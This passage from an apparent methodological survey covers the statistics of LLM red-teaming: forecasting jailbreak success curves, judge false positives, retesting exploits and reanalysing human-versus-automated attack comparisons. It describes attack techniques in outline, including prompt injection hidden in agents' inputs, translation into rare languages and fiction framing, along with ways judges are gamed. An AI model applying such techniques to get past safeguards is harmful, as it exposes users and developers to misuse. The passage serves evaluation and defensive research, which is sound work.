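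The power law was puzzling at first, because the chance that any one scenario survives falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that an average of many exponential curves can fall as a power law if the curves fall at sufficiently varied speeds. Easy scenarios disappear from the average early, and progressively harder ones then determine how fast it falls.

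They proved that if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average follows a power law with exponent b at large budgets. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. The Beta distribution satisfies this condition with b = α, but so do other distributions. The Beta model can therefore be wrong about the easy scenarios and still give a good forecast, as long as it is right about the hardest ones.

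Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Its success curve rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack could break every request within the available budget, so there was no long tail of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the curve.

The same thing must eventually happen with any finite list of breakable scenarios, because one of them is the hardest. Suppose 10% of a list is unbroken after 1,000 attempts. A power law with an exponent of 0.4 predicts that 5% will still be unbroken after 5,000. But if the hardest scenario has a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, less than 1% will still be unbroken. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes a late exponential rise reported by other researchers to the limited size of the datasets, not to a change in the underlying law. It also disputes that the curves follow a clean power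 law.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

A success curve shows how many scenarios an attacker breaks. A developer may instead want to know how dangerous the most effective query will be after users have sent a hundred times as many queries as the testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* addresses this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima.

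The researchers estimate each test query's probability, p, of producing the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 4/3. Dividing by 4/3 again gives 2.25, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.6%. Dividing once more gives about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

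The researchers tested this on queries written by a language model to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts that are too high are usually less dangerous for a developer, though they can still waste effort.

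They also used the forecasts to choose between two automated attackers with the same computing budget. One used a better model, but it needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per query. From a small sample of each attacker's queries, the researchers predicted which would find the more dangerous query if it received the whole budget. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time. In one example, the attacker with the better model was ahead at any given number of queries, but the researchers correctly predicted that the other would win because it could write ten times as many.

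Even a perfect estimate of how common dangerous queries are leaves some uncertainty about the worst one in a random set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore calculates the probability that at least one of n queries will exceed a chosen danger threshold. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a random set of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does.

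### When a forecast does not apply

The Beta model assumes that every scenario will eventually break, but some never do. A filter that always classifies the same text the same way will block a repeated attack every time, and a product may lack the tool an attack needs. Feng and colleagues extend the model to allow a share π of unbreakable scenarios. The curve then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%.

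In the earlier example, the team broke 60% of scenarios with 100 attempts. If 20% of all scenarios are unbreakable, the team broke 75% of the breakable ones. With α = 0.4 for those, 1,000 attempts would break 90% of them, or 72% of all scenarios, rather than the 84% forecast by ignoring the unbreakable ones. Ignoring them would also usually make the fitted α smaller, which would offset part of the error at first. But the forecast would still rise toward 100% as the budget grew, even though the true limit is 80%.

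A very hard scenario can produce the same run of failures as an unbreakable one, so π is hard to estimate from the test results. An analyst can instead look for a reason a scenario can't be broken, such as a fixed filter, or report forecasts for several plausible values of π.

The Beta model and its anchored forecast assume that the last attempt on a scenario has the same chance of success as the first, which may not hold for adaptive attackers. The forecast may be too low for a program that learns from refusals, and too high for one with only four methods, which may gain nothing after trying them all. Discovering a new technique halfway through a contest can change the chances of success on every scenario at once.

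One solution is to count each complete run of an adaptive attacker as a single attempt. If each run starts afresh, an analyst can use the Beta model to forecast the results of ten or a hundred runs, but not the result of one run that continues for ten times as long.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* has a similar limitation. Its misuse tests cover attackers that don't adapt, and the test queries come from the same distribution as the later queries. A beta test with ordinary users might therefore support a forecast for other ordinary users, but not for a criminal group that studies the system and changes its approach.

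### Time to first success

Researchers often report how many attempts an attacker needed for its first success. When an attacker reaches its limit without succeeding, they know only that the number is greater than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival times in medical trials are censored in the same way when some patients are still alive at the end of the study.

Averaging attempts over only the scenarios that an attacker broke can favor an attacker that breaks only easy ones. Suppose attackers A and B each have up to ten attempts on each of ten scenarios. A breaks all ten, in six attempts on average, while B breaks only two, in two attempts on average. By this measure, B looks three times as fast as A.

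If each failure counts as ten attempts, A's average is still 6 and B's is (2 × 2 + 8 × 10)/10 = 8.4. This is the average number of attempts used on each scenario, known as a restricted mean because of the limit. It doesn't estimate how many attempts B would need to break every scenario, which might be impossible. Dividing total attempts by scenarios broken shows the difference more clearly. A used 60 attempts to break ten scenarios, or six each, and B used 84 to break two, or 42 each.

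Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, report the average number of runs for successful cases only. They tested attacks on AI agents that operate a computer, using 50 cases with up to ten runs of the target agent per case. On the cases each attacker broke, their SIR attacker needed about half as many runs on average as a rival, MUZZLE. They note that this comparison probably favors MUZZLE, because it broke fewer cases and those were likely the easiest for it.

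The paper also gives the number of cases broken, so it is possible to count the failures at the limit:

| Target | SIR: cases broken | SIR: average runs, successes only | SIR: average runs, all cases | MUZZLE: cases broken | MUZZLE: average runs, successes only | MUZZLE: average runs, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 7 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 4 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
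| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 3 | 4.3 | 9.7 |

SIR is still ahead on all three targets, but the ratios are smaller. Against Opus 4.8, both attackers used most of their runs on cases they never broke. SIR's averages also leave out some of the work behind its successes. SIR keeps lessons from failed attacks in a library shared across cases, so its first run on one case can benefit from earlier failures on another.

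Zhang and colleagues also leave out failures in *Depth, Not Breadth*, where they report the median number of attempts to first success over broken requests only. But a median can include failures without assigning them an exact number. If an attacker breaks more than half the scenarios, the median over all scenarios is a known number of attempts, and if it breaks fewer than half, the median is "more than the limit".

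### Kaplan–Meier curves

Counting failures at the limit works when every scenario has the same limit. But some tests may end early because a server fails or an expert runs out of time. The Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses the data from each test up to the point where it ended.

At each attempt number s, let r(s) be the number of scenarios that are still unbroken and receive another attempt, and let d(s) be the number that break on that attempt. The estimated share still unbroken after t attempts is

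unbroken share = product over s from 1 to t of [1 − d(s)/r(s)]

Suppose a team attacks ten scenarios. Two break on the first attempt and none on the second. A server fault then ends four tests early, and one of the four remaining scenarios breaks on the third attempt.

| Attempt | Scenarios attacked | Scenarios broken | Share surviving this attempt | Estimated share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
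| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 60% |

The estimated success rate within three attempts is therefore 40%. Dividing the three successes by all ten scenarios would give 30%, as if the four interrupted tests had failed on a third attempt that never took place. Leaving those four tests out would give three out of six, or 50%, and ignore that their scenarios had survived two attempts. When no test ends early, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the observed share of scenarios unbroken after each attempt.

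*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to red teaming. Its automated attacker tries to lead an AI agent through a harmful task one step at a time. For each of 176 prompts, the attacker uses up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success. The paper's "discovery curve" plots the cumulative share of prompts broken against the number of strategies used.

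They also summarize the curve with one number, the sum of its heights from the first strategy to the last. With a limit of ten strategies, a scenario that breaks on the first gets ten points, one that breaks on the tenth gets one, and one that never breaks gets none. The score is the average of these points over all scenarios. In the earlier example, if each attempt is a new strategy, A scores 5 and B scores 1.8.

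An attacker scores higher by breaking more scenarios or by breaking them sooner, and the score doesn't show which it did. A third attacker that broke five of ten scenarios on its first attempt and never broke another would also score 5. The score can't replace the curve, because a developer would probably react very differently to that attacker than to A, which eventually broke every scenario.

Talokar and colleagues compare hazards to separate the effect of an attack's language from the difficulty of the task. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy will succeed if all the previous ones have failed. Their model estimates one hazard ratio for each language, relative to English, and allows each harmful task its own difficulty.

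A single ratio is accurate only if one attack has the same relative advantage at every budget. It would be misleading for the two attackers that Feng and colleagues compared. According to the fitted Beta distributions, ADV-LLM's chance of success on the first attempt is 1.8 times that of the random changes. On requests where the same attacker has already failed 100 times, the random changes have 2.3 times ADV-LLM's chance of success on the next attempt. An analyst should therefore plot the curves before estimating a ratio.

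The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that a test's early end is unrelated to how hard the scenario is. This usually holds when a random server fault ends the test, but often doesn't when a person gives up. If people abandon the hardest scenarios, the ones they continue to attack are easier than average, and the estimated success rate is too high. Organizers can avoid this by setting the attempt limit in advance and requiring people to continue until they succeed or reach it. If people are free to leave, organizers should record why each test ended and also calculate the result as if every abandoned scenario had survived to the limit.

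## Checking that the best exploit is real and repeatable

Success curves and max metrics are calculated as if every verdict were correct, but judges make mistakes. One false positive, a failure that the judge counts as a success, is enough to change a scenario's max from "no" to "yes". A team that makes more attempts therefore has more chances to get a false positive as well as to find a real exploit.

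### More attempts, more false successes

If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, a team that never succeeds has a 63% chance of being credited with at least one exploit after 100 attempts and a more than 99.99% chance after 1,000. A team whose attempts each have a 1% chance of succeeding has the same chances of finding a real exploit.

Even when some attempts succeed, most of the attempts the judge flags as successes can be failures. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the judge flags 90% of successes and 1% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, about ten will succeed. The judge will flag about nine of those and about 100 failures, so only about 8% of the flagged attempts will be real successes.

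A judge's published accuracy can hide this problem, because researchers often test judges on data with many successes. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe in *RedTWIZ* an automated attacker they entered in an Amazon tournament. The judge they chose for malicious code flagged 75% of the real successes, and 88% of the responses it flagged were real successes. But more than half of the examples in their data were real successes, and the published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 14% of failures. If the true success rate were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, only 5% of the responses it flagged would be real successes.

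Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter after many attempts. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. With one response per request, neither a keyword judge nor a judge built on the Qwen3 model counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the keyword judge counted a success on all 50 requests and the Qwen3 judge on 25. The keyword judge accepts any response that contains none of its listed refusal phrases, and some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The Qwen3 figure may also be wrong, since the researchers had no human labels to check it against.

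Some judges also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes asking the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a judge calls a borderline response harmful 30% of the time, all five of five verdicts will be "harmful" only 0.2% of the time. However, a real success that the judge recognizes 95% of the time will pass all five checks only 77% of the time.

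A prompt can pass every check without being harmful, contrary to the paper's conclusion. Repetition removes random errors, but a judge that always mistakes a certain kind of harmless response for a harmful one will make the same mistake five times.

### How judge errors bias the success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on the measured success rate when each scenario gets one attempt:

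E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

- E(ASR) is the success rate that the judge will report on average.
- α is the true probability of success.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge accepts.

The first term counts the real successes that the judge detects, and the second counts the failures that it wrongly accepts. A comparison can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

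An analyst who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. The correction is much less reliable when successes are rare. If the measured rate is 1.1% and the FPR is 1%, almost all the measured successes are false positives, and a slightly higher estimate of the FPR would make the corrected rate negative.

For k independent attempts with a true success rate of p, the chance that the judge accepts any one attempt is q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). The expected result is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^k, while the true chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the error rates from the earlier example (90% and 1%) and p = 0.1%, the two diverge quickly:

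| Attempts | True chance of at least one success | Chance that the judge reports one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |

False successes, like real ones, accumulate more slowly if they are concentrated in a few scenarios. Judge errors also affect the max less when nearly every scenario really breaks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a stronger one for attacks on an undefended model. The per-attempt success rate fell from 67.3% to 51.8%, but the attacker broke 98 of 100 requests under both judges.

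### When the judge favors one attacker

Using the same judge for both teams can still bias the comparison if the judge makes more mistakes on one team's results. Suppose a human team and an automated attacker each succeed on 0.5% of attempts, and the judge detects 90% of real successes from both. It wrongly accepts 0.2% of the human team's failures but 2% of the automated attacker's, perhaps because the automated attacker provokes stranger responses. After 100 attempts at a scenario, each has a 39% chance of having broken it, but the judge will report a success 48% of the time for the human team and 92% of the time for the automated attacker.

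Differences this large do occur between attack methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight methods on three models, with 50 requests per model. One method translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword judge and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge, so it ranked first under one judge and last under the other. Of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

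No judge was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, accepted 94 of the 150 translation results, while the Qwen3 judge accepted four. But for a method that hid requests in fiction, the classifier accepted none and the Qwen3 judge accepted 56.

Zhang and colleagues had two judges score identical responses from a model whose defense paraphrased each request before answering. One judge counted 1.9% of the attempts as successful and the other counted 18.2%. With 100 attempts per request, the first judge counted 41 requests as broken and the second counted 99. The researchers attribute the gap to responses that restated the harmful request, which the second judge flagged for harmful intent even when they gave no harmful help.

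*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels across five attack methods and four target models, and reports that the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the set left out the many obvious refusals that judges classify easily. The result understates how accurate judges are on all attempts. But a team's best exploit always comes from the flagged responses, so accuracy on those responses matters more for a max metric.

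The paper distinguishes two ways an attack can exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. An attacker that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request collects false positives by chance. An attacker that uses a judge's scores to improve its attacks can learn to produce responses that the judge wrongly accepts. People who see the judge's verdicts during a contest can learn this too, though usually more slowly.

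These experiments compare automated methods with one another, not with human attackers. The judge's errors probably favor programs more often than humans, since programs usually make more attempts and are more likely to train against a judge. To find out, an analyst has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each team, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for different attack methods.

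### The winner's curse

Choosing the exploit with the best measured score creates another error, even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a crowd has 100 candidate exploits that each work 20% of the time, and tests each one ten times. By luck, the best will succeed about 5.5 times on average, for a measured rate of 55%, but ten fresh tests of it would produce about two successes.

This is the winner's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in decision analysis in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, because its estimate is high partly by luck.

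The winner's curse is worse for teams with more candidates. If a smaller team had ten exploits of the same quality and tested each ten times, its best would have a measured success rate of about 41%. The crowd's best exploit would appear more reliable than the small team's, although all 110 exploits are equally good.

Real exploits differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, though by less than its score suggests. If the candidates' true success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, an exploit that worked s times in m tests should work in a fraction (α + s)/(α + β + m) of future tests. With α = 1 and β = 9, the average candidate works 10% of the time. One that worked in five of ten tests should work about 30% of the time, and one that worked in its only test about 18%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which the analyst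 should fit to all the candidates, including those that failed.

A severity score has the same problem. If a judge's scores are noisy, the highest-scoring response is likely to be one the judge scored too high.

### Measuring one attack many times

Repeating an exploit is the most direct way to learn how reliable it is. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each 50 times against a GPT-4o target with varying random seeds. Many attacks had success rates near zero, but another group succeeded much more often.

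A single test can easily misclassify an attack. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, and one that works 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing. Fifty runs are much more informative, though the estimated success rate for an attack with a true rate of 20% would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The repeated runs also helped the researchers improve their attacker. They gave a model pairs of similar attacks with different success rates and asked it to revise the attacker's instructions. This worked better than using pairs in which each attack had been tried only once, with one succeeding and the other failing.

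For each method, they generated ten revisions and kept the one with the highest average success rate. Unless they retested the chosen revision, the winner's curse inflated its reported improvement over the original. The inflation was probably small if they tested each revision on as many attacks as the original, because chance has little effect on an average over hundreds of attacks.

GPT-4o also served as the judge. If it consistently labeled a certain kind of harmless response as harmful, an attack that produced such responses would repeatedly appear to succeed. Retesting corrects for luck in the choice of exploit, but correcting for the judge's consistent mistakes requires an independent check.

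### A procedure for retesting

A fair check combines fresh runs with human review:

1. Before the test, decide how many exploits each team may put forward, how to choose them, how severe a result has to be and how many retests each exploit will get.
2. Use the original results only to choose the exploits.
3. Run each chosen exploit again in new conversations, on the same version of the target, with the target's normal randomness.
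4. Have a person review the responses without knowing which team produced them.
5. Report how often each exploit worked in the retest, with a confidence interval.

If an exploit works in 14 of 50 retests, its repeat rate is 28%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 42%. If a team retests five exploits and reports only the best result, the winner's curse returns. The team should either name its best exploit before the retest or report all five results.

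Reviewers may recognize an automated attack from its odd wording. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the people labeling responses saw the original harmful request and the target's response, but not the altered text the attacker sent. Hiding the altered text works when the response alone shows whether the attack succeeded. For an AI agent, reviewers may also need a record of its actions. Including some responses that the automated judge rejected lets reviewers estimate how many real successes the judge missed, and discourages them from assuming that everything they see is harmful.

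An exploit that takes a long conversation can be repeated in two ways. Resending the same messages tests the exploit itself, but the target may reply differently, and the later messages may then no longer make sense. Restarting the attacker tests its skill, but the attacker may find a different exploit. A report should state which method produced the repeat rate.

An exploit that fails every retest may still have been real. If it fails 50 times in a row, its true rate could still be almost 6%. An exploit that works 2% of the time gives an attacker an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If reviewers confirm that the original response was harmful, the developer has found a real failure whatever its repeat rate, which shows how easily someone else could cause it again.

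Whole experiments need retesting too. Zhang and colleagues repeated four of theirs with a new random seed, and the per-attempt success rate never changed by more than 0.32 percentage points. The number of broken requests changed little on three of the target models (from 67 to 69 on one), but fell from 15 to 8 on the fourth. Attacks on that model had succeeded only about 20 times in 10,000 attempts, so the number of different requests they broke was largely a matter of luck.

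They also recommend checking that the judge returned a verdict on every attempt. Their evaluation software recorded a failed call to the judge as a safe response, so an outage would have made an attacker look worse without producing an error message.

### Two kinds of success in one tournament

Human judges and automated tools can count different numbers of successful attacks because they check for different things. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament that RedTWIZ entered, in which five automated attackers each held 200 conversations with each of five defended coding assistants. An attacker could succeed by getting the assistant to write code with a security flaw or help with a cyberattack. A code-analysis tool checked for flawed code. If it found none, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority vote whether the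 assistant had helped with an attack.

Horal and colleagues break down their results from the second tournament by type of judge. Their percentages work out to 293 successes in 1,000 conversations according to the tool and 75 according to the experts, though their text gives 85 for the experts. Against one assistant, the tool found 60 successes and the experts found none.

The experts reviewed only the conversations in which the tool had found nothing, so they could not have rejected any of its successes. They also applied a different definition of success. The figures therefore do not support the suggestion in *RedTWIZ* that the human evaluation was stricter.

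The distinction still affects the ranking. Horal and colleagues report that they had more human-confirmed successes than any other team but came second on the overall score, which combined both kinds of success and rewarded variety. A developer who worries mainly about assistants helping criminals might prefer a ranking by human-confirmed successes, while one who worries about flawed code reaching customers would want to see the tool's results separately.

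### From any success to a serious one

Human review does not guarantee that a success is serious. In the Amazon tournament, the experts counted a success whenever a request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, malicious or not. Sahai and colleagues chose this rule because checking every piece of code would have been tedious and prone to error. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people could label a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

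To measure how much a stricter standard matters, Zhang and colleagues used three levels to grade every successful response that their disguised requests had produced against the SAGE defense. The lowest level was for responses with no real substance, such as placeholders or a restatement of the task, the middle for relevant but incomplete answers, and the highest for answers with enough specific detail to be useful. They then counted how many of the 100 requests for each model had at least one response at the highest level.

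| Target model | Requests with any success | Requests with useful detail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the 469 successful responses were at the lowest level and 12% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a person following their labeling rules would have marked a response as safe if it merely restated the task. The drop from 67 to 24 therefore comes partly from a higher standard and partly from removing the judge's false positives.

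The stricter count still has the weaknesses of a max metric, because one high grade was enough for a request to count. The same model judged both success and severity. Broken requests on Llama-3.1-8B had an average of seven successful responses each. If none of these responses contained useful detail but the grader wrongly gave 2% of them the highest grade, about 13% of the requests would still count as serious.

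The threshold for a successful exploit can decide which team wins. Suppose that, with equal budgets, a crowd breaks 30 of 40 scenarios and experts break 20, but the crowd gets useful detail on 5 and the experts on 12. The crowd is better at getting past the system's refusals, but the experts get dangerous output more often.

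## Recomputing comparisons of human groups with automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses using both a human contest and automated attackers, and 29 scenarios appeared in both. Each of the 29 was broken by at least one contestant, while an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario broke 69%. These figures compare the combined results of all the contestants with a single automated run, so the gap alone doesn't show that people are much better attackers than the program.

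The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Contestants saw the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission and competed for $20,000 in prizes. The search used one language model to rewrite earlier attacks and another to score the results from 1 to 10. It kept a varied set of the best attacks to draw on in the next round.

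### Fifty queries each, or fifty in total

Nasr and colleagues plot the share of scenarios broken against the number of queries. They count a scenario as broken by the humans if any participant succeeded within that number. They conclude that people used queries more efficiently than the search did, and that the best participant used "as few as 50 queries".

They do not say whether the budget on the human curve applies to each participant or to the whole crowd, but it probably applies to each participant. They warn that many people, though usually fewer than 500, attacked each scenario independently, while the search had only one run. They would hardly need that warning if the curve already summed everyone's queries.

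The contest's success rates support the same conclusion. On two challenges that combined GPT-5 mini with the Prompt Sandwiching defense, 0.2% and 0.3% of submissions succeeded. If the whole crowd had made 50 submissions to each, it would have had about a 1% chance of breaking both.

Suppose 300 people attacked a scenario with 50 queries each. The crowd would have 15,000 queries, about 19 times as many as the search. If every query had a 0.2% chance of success, one person would break the scenario 10% of the time, the search 80% of the time and the crowd almost always, even though all were equally skilled.

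A crowd that large can break every scenario even if its members are weak. If each of 300 people had an independent 1.2% chance of breaking any given scenario, they would have a 46% chance of breaking all 29 as a group, although each person would break an average of only 0.35 scenarios. The real contestants included much better attackers than that, but the crowd's 100% success rate does not show this.

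### The best of three people

Nasr and colleagues also compare the search with each of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke a reported 75% of the scenarios. The search broke 69%, more than either of the other two people.

The search broke 20 scenarios, or 69%. The person's 75% does not match a whole number of scenarios, since 21 would be 72% and 22 would be 76%. The most likely count is 22, with the percentage rounded down, which would put the person two scenarios ahead. Even if the person broke every scenario the search did and two more, this would be weak evidence that the person is the better attacker. If two attackers are equally good and only one of them breaks a given scenario, either is equally likely to be the one that breaks it, so with two such scenarios, a particular attacker would break both 25% of the time.

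The 75% is also a maximum, because it is the score of the best of three people. If all three were as good as the search, with a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, the best of them would break about 22 on average, which matches the actual result. The expected lead would be smaller if some scenarios were easy for everyone and others nearly impossible, because scores would then vary less. Among four equally good attackers, the search would come first only a quarter of the time, so its second place is no sign that it was worse than the people.

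The three people may not be typical either. They had enough time or determination to try every scenario, and a more skilled contestant who skipped a few would not appear in this comparison. Nasr and colleagues add that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and say they would trust the result more if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each.

### What restarting the search could add

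Each contestant who attacked a scenario started afresh, whereas the automated search started only once per scenario. Whether more starts would help the search depends on why it failed on nine scenarios.

One run of the automated search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios, or 69%. If the nine failures were bad luck, each new run would have a 69% chance of breaking any scenario, and four independent runs would break 1 − 0.31⁴, or 99%. If the search can never break those nine scenarios, four runs would still break 69%. The published totals are consistent with both cases. If the chance of success instead varies widely between scenarios, following a Beta distribution with α = 0.69 and β = 0.31 (which has a mean of 69%), four runs would break 87%, or about 25 of the 29.

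Nasr and colleagues believe that restarts would help significantly, because results varied a lot between runs. But some of the failures clearly depended on the target. In their wider tests of the Spotlighting defense, the search succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% against GPT-5 mini. The true figure for four runs therefore probably lies between the extremes.

Restarting the search might not require more queries in total. A run usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the original 800 would cover four runs of 200. Nasr and colleagues suspect that additional queries would be more useful in parallel runs than at the end of a long one.

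The comparison is therefore little evidence that a typical contestant was better than the search. A developer still has a reason to hold a contest, because the crowd broke nine scenarios that one run of the search missed.

### A defense that appears to help attackers

The contest's per-attempt success rates have a different problem. The organizers ran each challenge with and without a defense and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. For Spotlighting, the results were:

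| Model | Change with Spotlighting, in percentage points | Without defense | With Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +14.9 | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Command A Reasoning | +12.3 | 20.5% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | +10.7 | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | +0.7 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | −0.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4 | −8.2 | 10.9% | 2.7% |

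On four of the six models, attackers succeeded more often with the defense switched on. Across all five defenses, this happened in 17 of the 30 comparisons. Some defenses may backfire, but a change in who was attacking could also produce this pattern.

Suppose novices succeed on 10% of submissions without a defense and 8% with it, while experts succeed on 70% and 60%. The defense makes both groups less successful. But if novices make 700 of 1,000 submissions to the undefended model and 300 of 1,000 to the defended one, and experts make the rest, the overall success rates are 28% without the defense and 44% with it. These rates are close to the real figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

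Contestants chose which challenges to attack, so skilled people could easily have made up a larger share of the attackers on some than on others. Contestants could also have reused an attack that had worked on the other version of the same task. The organizers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

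Nasr and colleagues give two general reasons for caution in these comparisons. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have flooded the site with submissions, perhaps using a script, so their average can make people look weaker than a program. People and programs also use very different amounts of resources per attempt, so a program that needs more queries may still finish sooner or find more successful attacks.

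The definition of success probably also changes between parts of the paper. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants defeated every challenge, but the success rate is 0.0% for two GPT-5 configurations with the Protect AI detector. An attack scored in the contest only if the agent could still finish the user's task, and the paper's main results omit this condition. Readers need to check which rule applies to these rates before combining them with the crowd's 100%.

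### Expert teams and six automated methods

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger human lead. The study hired experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before those models were released, to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

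On three open-source defenses, the people succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests. The researchers also ran six automated methods and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. The people beat this combined result by 43 percentage points on a defense called RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA.

Li and colleagues also attacked a closed-source defense, CYGNET, and succeeded on 70.4% of requests. The 0% figure for automated attacks comes from the CYGNET developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two figures directly.

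The human figures come from up to three people per request, each with 30 minutes. If three people always had a try, that alone could explain part of the lead, but the rules for granting extra trials were narrow:

1. One person attacked the model and rated the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. A second person started from scratch if the first had partial success. The published procedure provides no second trial after an outright failure.
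3. A reviewer checked each claimed full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person started from scratch.

None of them saw the others' attempts. The paper does not break down successes by trial, but we can calculate the lowest possible success rate for a single trial.

If each request received three independent attempts, and every attempt had the same chance of success, a 51.7% success rate within three attempts would imply a 21.5% rate for one. The lowest possible rate for one attempt is 17.2%, a third of 51.7%, which would require that no two people succeed on the same request. Both calculations treat the red teamers as interchangeable.

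| Defense | Human teams | One trial, if three were independent | One trial, lowest possible | Best automated method | Any of six automated methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 21.5% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 37.4% | 25.1% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 50.6% | 29.3% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

Even at the lowest possible success rate, one person would still beat all six automated methods combined on RR and LAT, but might not on DERTA. These calculations put the humans at a large disadvantage, since most requests cannot have received three trials if the first person usually either succeeded or failed outright. They also compare one human trial with the best of six methods.

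### Effort on both sides

Successful human attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes on RR, 17.3 on LAT and 12.6 on DERTA, excluding failures. If every failed request used one full half hour, the total comes to about 87 hours on RR, 82 on LAT and 59 on DERTA, not counting any second or third trials. At $139 an hour, the cost of the experts in *Render Before Reading*, the human attacks would cost roughly $8,000 to $12,000 per defense.

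The automated methods ran with HarmBench's default settings, which limit computing steps rather than hours. Two of them also had access to the model's weights and gradients, while the human red teamers had only a chat window and three temperature settings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more and that controlling for cost might change the results.

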